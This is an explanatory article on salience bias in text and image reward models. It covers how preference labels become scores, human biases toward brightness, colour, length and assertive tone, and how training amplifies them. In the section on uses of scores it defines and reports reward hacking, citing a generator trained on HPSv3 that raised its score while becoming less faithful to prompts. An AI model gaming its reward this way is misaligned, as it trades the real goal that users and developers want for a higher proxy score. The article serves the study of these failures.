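# Salience bias in reward models for text and images

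## What reward models are, and what it means to overweight a feature

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a single score to another system's output, such as a chatbot's answer or a generated picture. It learns from records of which of two outputs a person, or sometimes another model, preferred. The score stands in for human judgement where asking a person each time would be too slow or expensive. Lambert (2025) calls the score "at best a proxy objective" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training method that brought reward models into wide use.

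Reward models may overweight features that are easy to notice, because they learn from the choices of human judges, who often give such features more weight than they deserve. The suspected features include length, formatting and a confident tone in text, and vivid colour, brightness and attractive faces in images.

### How a preference becomes a label

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of biases in reward models, gives two answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise. The short one reads, "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The other makes the same three points in about forty words, with "muscular fortification" in place of "strengthens muscles". To turn these into a preference pair, a human annotator reads the question and both answers and marks one as better. The dataset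 stores the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardBench 2* that labels can also come from language models or from checks against a known correct answer.

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application in which a user types a prompt, sees two generated pictures, and picks one or declares a tie. A new picture replaces the rejected one, and the user chooses again. They trained their reward model on 583,747 such examples from 4,375 users. Other groups pay annotators instead. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank between four and nine pictures per prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so 8,878 prompts yielded 136,892 comparisons.

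An annotator's choice between two outputs combines several judgements. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows two river scenes in which the more attractive picture matches its prompt less well. An annotator who has to pick one must weigh beauty against accuracy, and the label does not record how they did so. People also weigh the two differently. Any two of the annotators Xu and colleagues employed agreed on only about 65% of pairs.

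### Fitting the score

A reward model for text usually starts as a language model. Engineers add a small final layer that turns the network's last internal state into one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters. The Bradley–Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons from 1952, links these numbers to the labels. It assumes that every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ gives the form in general use:

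$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability of preferring one output is thus the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of this loss over all pairs, with $y_c$ the chosen output and $y_r$ the rejected one:

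$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen output scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. The pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore have the largest effect on its parameters during training.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every output for a given prompt changes nothing, so scores for different prompts have no common zero. *HPS v2* (2023), the software page of one image reward model, therefore warns users to compare only images that share a prompt. The loss also doesn't account for why the annotator chose an output. Any feature that is more common among chosen outputs than rejected ones can help lower the loss, whether the annotator valued the feature, only noticed it, or was responding to something else that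 often accompanies it.

### The image reward models in common use

An image reward model scores a generated picture, usually together with its prompt. Six of them recur in the research:

- ImageReward, from Xu and colleagues, builds on BLIP, a network that processes pictures and text together, and learned from their 137,000 comparisons.
- PickScore, from Kirstain and colleagues, fine-tunes CLIP, a network that represents pictures and captions as vectors and places matching ones close together, on the Pick-a-Pic choices.
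- HPSv2, which Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) presented in *Human Preference Score v2*, also fine-tunes CLIP, with a dataset of 798,090 human choices.
- HPSv2.1 is an update from early 2024 for which, according to *HPS v2*, the developers used higher-quality training data.
- MPS, from Zhang and colleagues, learned from 918,315 image pairs and can score a picture separately for aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality.
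- HPSv3, which Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe in *HPSv3*, replaces CLIP with a larger vision-language model and learned from 1.17 million comparisons.

Their training objectives are slight variations on the Bradley–Terry loss. PickScore's objective treats a tie as a target probability of one half. HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each score, and its loss averages the logistic probability over the two images' score distributions so that uncertain labels harm training less.

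Researchers also take rewards from two scorers that were not trained on preference pairs of this kind. The first, from *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022), is a linear model fitted to people's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how much they liked an image. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used this predictor directly as its reward. The predictor does not see the prompt, as *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) points out, so it does not penalize a beautiful image that fails to match the prompt. The second scorer is plain CLIP, which measures how well an image and caption match. Some recent training methods combine it with HPSv2.1, according to a survey of rewards by Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*.

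General-purpose language models can also judge answers, without a scoring layer. A developer gives the model a question and two answers and asks which is better, or asks it to rate each one. In mid-2025 Malik and colleagues compared these judges with dedicated reward models on a benchmark made up mostly of questions with one right answer among four. The best dedicated reward model, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 as a judge.

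### What the scores are for

A reward model scores the outputs of a generator, called the policy. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N, which draws N outputs from the policy for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Xu and colleagues picked one picture out of 64 this way. In a similar test by Kirstain and colleagues, human raters preferred PickScore's selection to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time, and to an aesthetics predictor's selection 85.1% of the time. So reward models do contain useful information about what people like, even if they are biased.

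Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out the classical form of this procedure, in which training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}_D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

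Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the policy before this training, and $D$ the collection of prompts. The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's outputs become less like those of $\pi_{\text{base}}$; $\beta$ sets its strength. Without a restraint like this, training can push the policy towards unusual outputs on which the score is wrong.

When that happens, the model is reward hacking, which means raising its score in ways that do not improve, or that worsen, what the score was meant to measure. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on HPSv3 alone for 1,000 steps. Its HPSv3 score rose by 33%, while a separate measure of how faithfully the pictures followed their prompts fell by roughly 14%. HPSv3's annotators had judged prompt match as well as beauty, so the loss of faithfulness is a failure by the reward's own standard.

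Reward models also have two less noticed uses, filtering training data and evaluating generators. The developers of Stable Diffusion v1, an early open image generator, trained it on images that Schuhmann's predictor had rated 5 or higher, so the predictor's preferences shaped the generator before anyone tuned it against a reward. In evaluation, researchers rank competing generators by their average score over a fixed list of prompts. If they use the same family of reward models to train a generator and to evaluate it, a generator that has learned the models' bias will appear to have improved.

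### Salience, surface features and overweighting

Salience is how readily a feature draws attention, regardless of how much it matters to the judgement. A surface feature is a property that a judge can notice without checking content, such as length, formatting, tone, colour or brightness. The terms overlap but are not the same. For example, a third arm in a portrait is highly salient, and it is also a serious defect that a judge should penalize.

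A reward model overweights a feature when the feature changes the score more than it changes careful human judgement, with everything else held fixed. A model can therefore favour a feature without overweighting it, because careful people may like the feature too. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favoured list-formatted answers over prose in 89.5% of their test pairs, but people also mostly chose the lists, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs.

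Suppose careful judges compare two versions of an answer that differ only in length, and choose the longer one with probability $q$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model matches their choices if it scores the longer version higher by $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If the judges choose the longer version 55% of the time, the difference should be about 0.2. A reward model that scores it higher by 1 predicts that the judges will choose it 73% of the time, so it overweights length, even though it correctly scores the longer version higher.

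Questions with several equally good answers provide a simple check on a reward model. Malik and colleagues include prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", to which red and green are both correct. If a reward model scores those two answers differently, the difference must come from something other than correctness. Their metric measures whether the score gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

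A correlation between length and score does not by itself show bias. A longer answer may cover more of the question, work through an example or mention an exception, and a careful reader would then rate it higher too. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore reject simple correlation and use counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one output that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. Such pairs are hard to make. Their padded answer about exercise also specifies thirty minutes a day, names jogging and cycling, and mentions the hormone cortisol, so someone who picks it may prefer it for the added facts rather than its length.

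Correlations in image data mislead in the same way. According to the software page, an aesthetics predictor agreed with 76.8% of human choices on the HPSv2 test set, close to the 78.1% for a single human. That set mixes strong generators with very weak ones, whose pictures probably fail on both looks and content, so the high agreement doesn't mean that people choose pictures on looks alone. On a newer test set with images from ten better generators, the predictor agreed with only 57.8% of human choices, compared with 65.4% for a single human.

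### Three claims to keep apart

The hypothesis that reward models overweight conspicuous features combines three claims. Any of them could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Inheritance is the claim that reward models overweight a conspicuous feature because annotators favoured it beyond its worth and the models were trained to reproduce their choices. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data of several open reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of the two answers used list formatting, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. This is consistent with inheritance, but it is only a correlation, and the answers with lists may have been better. The claim would be weakened if careful judges, working with counterfactual pairs, favoured the feature as strongly as the original annotators had, since there would then be no excess to inherit.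 It would also be weakened if a model favoured the feature just as strongly after training on labels that did not favour it.

A separate claim is that training itself adds weight, so that the score responds to the feature more than even the labels warrant. Across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, the correlation between a feature and the reward model's choices averaged +0.36, compared with −0.12 for human choices on the test pairs. The gap is large, but different people judged the test pairs and the training pairs, so a lean in the original labels could account for some of it. A cleaner test would compare the model with its own training labels, feature by feature. If, with content held equal, a feature changes the score by no more than the log-odds in those labels, then training has added no weight.

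The remaining claim is that selecting outputs by the score, or training a policy on it, turns a modest excess of a feature into a gross one. Hong and colleagues observed over-saturated colours in pictures from a generator trained on HPS, which is consistent with this claim. A feature that stays level as N grows or as the KL penalty weakens would count against it, as would a feature that grows just as fast under a reward that doesn't favour it, because something else in the training must then be responsible. Where the feature does grow, careful judges still have to look at the outputs, since a policy may write longer answers because they are better.

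## How conspicuous features sway human judges

Reward models can inherit a bias towards conspicuous features only if the people who label their training data have that bias. Some of the best evidence that people have it comes from shopping experiments, in which researchers can make a product stand out without changing anything the buyer cares about.

### Brightness and the choice of a snack

In *Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice* (2011), Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues asked seven hungry people to rank 15 snacks from most to least liked. Each person then made 1,050 choices between two snacks on a screen crowded with other items. The experimenters showed one of the two at full brightness and dimmed everything else to 65%. A pattern covered the display after 70 to 500 milliseconds, and people chose by moving their eyes towards the snack they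 wanted. Afterwards they ate the snack they had picked in one randomly drawn trial, so their choices had a real consequence.

When people chose between two snacks shown for less than 200 milliseconds, brightness influenced their choices more than their own rankings of the snacks did. Rankings had more influence at longer exposures, but brightness still had a significant effect at 500 milliseconds. Its effect fell from more than three times that of moving a snack up one place in the ranking at the shortest exposures to less than that of one place at the longest. The bias was also weaker when people had a stronger preference. When they had ranked the dimmer snack higher by fewer than seven places, they still chose the brighter one at least 40% of the time. When the gap was wider, they chose the favourite more than 70% of the time if they had at least 300 milliseconds to look.

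To imitate a shopper who is also on the phone, the experimenters repeated the test with five people who had to keep a running count, adding one when a cross on the screen turned green and subtracting one when it turned red. Exposures now ranged from 100 to 1,500 milliseconds. Brightness affected choices at every exposure, and preference clearly outweighed it only at 1.5 seconds. When the same five people chose by pressing a button, preference became dominant at one second, but brightness still affected their choices.

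Under this mental load, the effect of brightness did not shrink steadily as people got more time, which surprised the experimenters. They suggested afterwards that counting slows down the comparison between snacks, so both brightness and preference take longer to affect the choice. The experiments don't support a simple rule that slower choices are less biased. They also can't show that the bias survives long deliberation, since people saw the snacks for at most 1.5 seconds with the counting task and half a second without it. A thousand choices per person give a precise measurement of each individual, but samples of seven and five people are too small to learn much about how people differ.

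Milosavljevic and colleagues explain the bias by attention: people look longer at bright objects and come to value what they look at. But people also look longer at things they already like, so Pleskac, Yu and colleagues directed participants' attention themselves in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*. They showed 61 people two flickering clouds of dots. About half chose which cloud to be paid from, with more dots meaning more money, and the rest judged which cloud had more dots on average. Just before the clouds appeared, a red dot flashed on one side of the screen, and participants knew it carried no information.

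The flash shifted choices by the equivalent of 11 dots among people choosing a payment and 8 dots among people judging numbers, for clouds that averaged 110 to 150 dots. Most of the effect appeared even when people were only reporting what they saw. The 3-dot difference between the groups is the evidence that attention also raises an option's value.

It is less clear how much salience matters in ordinary shopping. *Predicting Product Preferences on Retailers' Web Shops* (van Loon, Hermsen and Naber, 2022) describes a study in a real supermarket where researchers could predict purchases from how long shoppers looked at each product, and adding the product's salience did not improve the prediction. But if salience works by making people look longer, the looking time would already include its effect.

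### A formula for salience

A snack's brightness on a screen has nothing to do with its taste. Annotators also see features that matter somewhat, such as the length of an answer, and may give them too much weight. *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2012) presents a mathematical theory of this kind of error for choices between gambles, in which people overweight the payoffs that differ most, in proportion, from what the other gamble would pay.

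"Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk" offers an explanation for a well-known inconsistency in how people choose between gambles. Most people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. If experimenters replace the 66% chance of $2,400 that both options share with nothing, most people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. According to the paper, the possibility of getting nothing stands out in the first choice because the alternative is a certain $2,400, while the $2,500 stands out in the second because both options will probably pay nothing.

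Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, extended the theory to ordinary goods. Each good $k$ has a quality $q_k$ and a price $p_k$, both measured in dollars, and an undistorted consumer values it at $q_k - p_k$. The salience of an attribute depends on its level $a_k$ in that good and its average level $\bar a$ among the goods on offer. One formula they use is

$$s(a_k, \bar a) = \frac{|a_k - \bar a|}{a_k + \bar a}$$

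An attribute is more salient the further it lies from the average. The denominator makes a given difference less noticeable when all the levels are high, so $10 seems a larger gap between cheap things than between expensive ones. The consumer then gives extra weight to whichever attribute is more salient:

$$V_k = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2}{1+\delta}\,q_k - \dfrac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\,p_k & \text{if quality is more salient} \\[2ex] \dfrac{2\delta}{1+\delta}\,q_k - \dfrac{2}{1+\delta}\,p_k & \text{if price is more salient} \end{cases}$$

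The parameter $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 there is no distortion, and as it approaches 0 the consumer ignores everything except the salient attribute.

Suppose a consumer values a French wine at $30 and an Australian one at $20. A shop charges $20 and $10 for them, and a restaurant charges $60 and $50. In both places the French wine is worth $10 more and costs $10 more, so an undistorted consumer would be indifferent. With $\delta = 0.5$, the salient attribute gets a weight of 4/3 and the other a weight of 2/3:

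| Place and wine | Salience of quality | Salience of price | Value to the consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, French | 0.09 | 0.14 | −6.7 |
| Shop, Australian | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Restaurant, French | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Restaurant, Australian | 0.11 | 0.05 | −6.7 |

The consumer picks the Australian wine in the shop, where price is more salient, and the French one in the restaurant, where quality is more salient.

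Adding a third option can also flip the choice. Suppose the shop adds a wine with a quality of $30 and a price of $30. The average price rises to $20, which is what the French wine costs, so its price no longer stands out and its quality does. The consumer now picks the French wine, although neither of the original wines has changed. A Bradley–Terry model can't represent this reversal, because it gives each item one strength regardless of the alternatives. ImageReward's annotators ranked several pictures at a time. If people judge pictures as they judge these wines, the label on a pair could depend partly on the other pictures in the batch.

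For two chatbot answers, the theory implies that length will sway a judge most when one answer is several times as long as the other and they are almost equally accurate. This application goes beyond the theory's assumptions, because Bordalo and colleagues assume that the consumer knows the quality and price of every option, whereas an annotator has to find out whether an answer is accurate.

### Colour and judged image quality

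For images, vision researchers have tested whether people prefer stronger colours. In *Naturalness and image quality*, de Ridder, Blommaert and Fedorovskaya (1995) altered colour images of natural scenes, either multiplying the chroma (colour strength) of every pixel by a constant or changing the hue. Ten people rated the results for quality and naturalness. Any shift in hue lowered both ratings. Changes in chroma mattered less, and people slightly preferred pictures more colourful than the ones they found most natural. In *Chroma Variations and Perceived Quality of Color Images of Natural Scenes*, Fedorovskaya et al. (1997) likewise found in three experiments that people generally preferred slightly more colourful versions to the originals.

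In the experiments reported in *Naturalness and Image Quality* (de Ridder, 1996), pictures looked steadily more colourful as saturation increased, but their judged quality always rose to a maximum and then declined. Viewers preferred somewhat unnatural colour, and this preference was strongest at the pictures' original lightness and weakened as the pictures got darker.

A later study by Kuijsters, IJsselsteijn and colleagues, *Influence of Chroma variations on Naturalness and Image Quality of Stereoscopic Images*, gives an idea of where the peak lies. Twenty people viewed two scenes at six levels of chroma, from 0.4 to 1.8 times the original. They rated quality highest at 1.2 times the original and naturalness highest at the original level, and both ratings were lower at 1.8 times. The difference between the two kinds of rating was very small, though, and statistically significant only for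 pictures shown in 3D. Kalenova, Toivanen and Bochko found that the best level also varies with the picture, and is close to the original for some scenes and well away from it for others.

People may have good reason to like slightly stronger colour. Kuijsters and colleagues suggest that it makes the objects in a picture easier to tell apart. A modest bonus for colour in an image reward model could therefore be justified. The model is overweighting colour if its score keeps rising with stronger colour after people's ratings start to fall.

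### Assertive and complex text

Readers notice the tone of an answer immediately but have to do some work to check its facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how this affects people who judge text. They paid crowdworkers to look for ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by four language models and by people. A separate group rated the overall quality of the texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

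The crowdworkers agreed least about factual errors, with a score of 0.64 on a measure that corrects for chance, and most about refusals to answer, with 0.94. A refusal is obvious, while checking a fact takes much more effort. Refusals also lowered the quality ratings the most, and factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered them much less. Some of this difference is reasonable, since an answer with one wrong detail may be more useful than no answer.

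Crowdworkers also let one fault affect their judgement of others. To check that they were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the prompt.

In their next experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of the answers with preambles, short instructions that the model receives but the crowdworkers don't see. One preamble told the model to be authoritative and persuasive, and another told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic. Two more asked for complex technical language or for short words suited to a child. Five models wrote 1,500 outputs, and separate groups of crowdworkers judged their errors, overall quality,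 and assertiveness and complexity.

Changing an answer's style might change how many errors it actually contains, so the three researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found an error. It excludes refusals, which the cautious preamble had increased from 3.5% to 24% of outputs.

| Style of answer | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresents the prompt, crowdworkers | Misrepresents the prompt, researchers |
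|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preamble | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |

Crowdworkers found factual errors in cautious answers more than three times as often as in assertive ones. The researchers, by contrast, found errors about half as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones, partly because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. Complexity did not mislead the crowdworkers in the same way, since their estimates of factual errors were similar for complex and simple answers.

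The researchers' figures are less precise than they look. If the 300 examples were spread evenly over the five styles, each percentage is based on about 60 answers, and the difference between assertive answers and those with no preamble is two or three errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Still, they found factual errors eleven times as often as the crowdworkers did in assertive answers but less than twice as often in cautious ones, and that contrast is harder to explain by chance.

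Ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and at 0.53 with ratings of complexity. Hosking and colleagues say that the direction of cause is hard to determine. An assertive tone may make an answer seem better, or people may perceive a good answer as more assertive. The preambles provide some evidence that tone affects quality ratings, because the assertive one raised them slightly and the cautious one produced the worst-rated answers. But the preambles also changed the content, so they don't isolate the effect of tone. Quality ratings rose with length up to the point where repetition became a problem, following a curve like the one for colour.

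Training on such judgements may also make models more assertive, though Hosking and colleagues call their evidence for this preliminary. At the same rated quality, crowdworkers found Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, more assertive than the other models. Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without that kind of reinforcement learning, was the least assertive for its quality. The two models differ in many other ways, but the comparison does show that an answer can earn a high rating without an especially assertive tone.

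### How far labelling resembles the laboratory

Annotators often work under conditions like those in which Milosavljevic and colleagues found the strongest bias. Many of their choices are close, as the frequent disagreements among ImageReward's annotators suggest. Annotators of text also have to keep a prompt and two answers in mind. Hosking and colleagues showed two outputs at a time instead of five because they expected five to overload people.

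The haste of paid raters is a weaker parallel to the snack experiments. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for rating the quality of a pair, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than 1.4 minutes. That is little time to read a news article and two summaries of it, and payment by the pair rewards speed. But raters may still have had about fifty times the longest exposure in the snack experiments. Those experiments are probably a better guide to how people judge pictures, which they can take in quickly, than to how they judge long answers.

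Participants in the snack experiments already knew how much they liked each snack, and more time helped them find it on the screen. Annotators may have to judge claims that are hard to verify, and if they don't know whether a claim is true, extra time doesn't help unless they spend it checking. The crowdworkers who looked for errors earned twice as much per pair and had instructions to use Wikipedia or Google, but they still reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did.

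Another difference is that brightness in the snack experiments was a feature of the display, not the food, so it was never a good reason to choose a snack. Brightness and colour are part of a generated picture, so an annotator who picks the brighter picture may simply like it better.

The task can also change what annotators pay attention to. In Hosking and colleagues' study, some crowdworkers rated overall quality after going through the list of errors. For almost every type of error, their ratings followed the errors more closely than those of people who had not seen the list.

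## How training turns a lean in the labels into a reward

Annotators may lean only slightly towards a conspicuous feature. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that in one of the datasets it examined, people chose the longer of two answers 55.7% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would be wrong almost half the time, but a reward model trained on these labels can still consistently add to an answer's score for length.

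### The bonus that a lean implies

Consider a reward model that can see only which of two answers is longer. It has one number to learn, the bonus $w$ that it adds to the longer answer's score. If the longer answer wins in a share $p$ of the training pairs, the average Bradley–Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -p\log\sigma(w) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-w)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(w) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(w) = p$, or $w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A share of 55.7% gives $w = \ln(0.557/0.443)$, or about 0.23. A share of 63.1%, the largest that Singhal and colleagues found, gives about 0.54.

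Such a model is calibrated because it correctly predicts how often people will choose the longer answer. More data of the same kind makes the estimate of the bonus more precise but doesn't shrink the bonus, which may still be too large. If the longer answers won only because they were better, careful judges would have no preference between a long and a short answer of equal quality, and the right bonus for length would be zero.

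A small bonus for length also has a large effect on selection. When two answers are otherwise equal, the longer one scores higher, so a developer who keeps the higher-scoring answer always keeps the longer one, even though the annotators would have chosen it only 55.7% of the time.

### When longer answers are also better

A real reward model reads the whole answer, so it could give length and quality separate weights, but the training data may not determine what those weights should be. Suppose the longer answer in every pair is also the better one and wins 73% of the time. The two weights must then add up to 1, but a model that puts all the weight on quality fits the labels exactly as well as one that puts it all on length.

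Only pairs in which the shorter answer is better can separate the effect of length from that of quality. Suppose there are 50 such pairs out of 1,000, and annotators care only about quality. The correct weight for length is zero, but an estimate from these data has a standard error of about 0.16, so a weight of 0.2 in either direction would not be unusual by chance.

More data would cure that kind of error, but not every kind. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out where the weights settle with unlimited data. They analysed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs with the same logistic loss but without a separate reward model. They assumed that the score is a weighted sum of features and that score differences stay small. Let $q$ and $\ell$ be the chosen answer's lead over the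 rejected one in quality and in length. With one feature of each kind, their solution gives length a weight proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[q^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}[q\ell]\,\mathbb{E}[q]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training pairs. The first term is positive when chosen answers tend to be longer. The second subtracts the part of that lead that quality accounts for. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry rule and respond only to quality, and the model measures quality perfectly, the terms cancel and length gets no weight.

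A reward model has to estimate quality from the text, however, and its estimate will be noisy. Random noise in $q$ raises $\mathbb{E}[q^2]$ and leaves the other averages unchanged, so training itself adds a bias by giving length a positive weight, even though the annotators ignored length. More pairs from the same source don't help, because the averages stay the same.

Moya and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between hotels. A hotel's true value depended on facts such as price, rating and distance from a convention centre. In the training pairs, irrelevant facts such as lobby size and number of employees were almost perfectly correlated with that value. The trained model picked the better hotel 92% of the time on similar pairs, 74% of the time when the irrelevant facts were unrelated to value, and 64% of the time when they favoured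 the worse hotel. It had also learned something about price and rating, or it would have scored below 50% on the last test.

A small neural network trained on artificial data did worse. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, the authors' summary of the work, reports that the network's accuracy was around 25% with the correlation reversed and did not improve as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

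### Length in three preference datasets

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-7B, an early open language model, on three datasets labeled in very different ways. WebGPT contains 19,600 comparisons by human annotators of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and the answer with more upvotes is labeled as chosen. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of answers written by a language model and labeled according to the instructions it was given. For example, the rejected answer might come from a prompt that asked for unhelpful output.

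They then drew eight answers to each prompt from a policy and measured how closely the reward model's scores followed the answers' lengths. They trained a second set of reward models on data balanced by discarding pairs until the longer answer won half the time at each size of length difference. The table also lists the bonus each lean in the labels would imply for a model that saw only which answer was longer.

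| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Annotators | Upvotes | Instructions to a model |
| Pairs in which the longer answer wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Implied bonus for length | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy of reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

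WebGPT's labels lean least toward longer answers, but its reward scores correlate most strongly with length. This is possible because the correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes along with length, not the size of the bonus for length. The correlation will be high if the model has learned little else. On WebGPT, the reward model was right only about six percentage points more often than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

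The correlations also don't show that the extra length was worthless. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cautions that spurious correlation alone does not explain length bias well, and recommends separating how desirable an answer is from how much information it contains.

Balancing had a different effect on each dataset. On WebGPT it removed the correlation with length and nearly all of the accuracy. Some loss was inevitable, since the model could no longer use the lean in the test pairs, but the result suggests that it had learned few other useful features. On Stack the balanced model still predicted 61.9% of choices, and its scores had almost no correlation with length, so reward models can learn other features. On RLCD the correlation barely changed. Balancing makes length useless as a predictor on its own, but the score can still depend on something that accompanies length, such as the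 number of suggestions in an answer.

Singhal and colleagues tested which pairs reward models learn from. They trained the models for five passes through the data and recorded how far the chosen answer outscored the rejected one in each pair. For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, so the models had learned little from them. When the models strongly favored one answer, it was usually the longer one, whether or not it was the chosen answer. This pattern was clearest on WebGPT. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small number of easy pairs, in which length correctly predicts the chosen answer, dominate the training. A larger model didn't solve the problem, since moving to 13 billion parameters raised accuracy only slightly.

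The bias can arise without hired judges working in haste. StackExchange users vote without pay, and they too may be drawn to long answers. RLCD uses no human judges, and its lean presumably arises because a model writes less when instructed to give an unhelpful answer. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar effect in datasets where one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. In some of these datasets, length alone is enough to identify which model wrote an answer, and in others bold type and heading marks are.

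Training does not always favour length. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on harmlessness labels, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, probably because a brief refusal is often the safest answer. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used dialogues labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that longer answers scored higher.

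Newer models have the same weakness. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model from Qwen3-4B, a language model released in 2025, with the standard Bradley–Terry loss. They tested it on the RM-Bench benchmark, which presents right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The model was 91.3% accurate on the easy comparisons, where the right answer has the more elaborate style. It was only 41.3% accurate, worse than guessing, on the hard ones, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A version with twice as many parameters reached 49.8% on the hard comparisons.

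### Why networks favour features that are easy to extract

When two features fit the labels about equally well, the network's tendencies help determine which one it uses. Shortcut learning occurs when a network relies on a feature that predicts the labels in training but is not what the task is about. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains it by separating two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

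They created artificial data in which they could set the two properties independently. Each example had a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was no more reliable. They encoded both in a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal. A feature that carries some information deserves some weight, so they compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data.

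When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it more even though it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in networks with more layers. Linear models had little of it, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced it.

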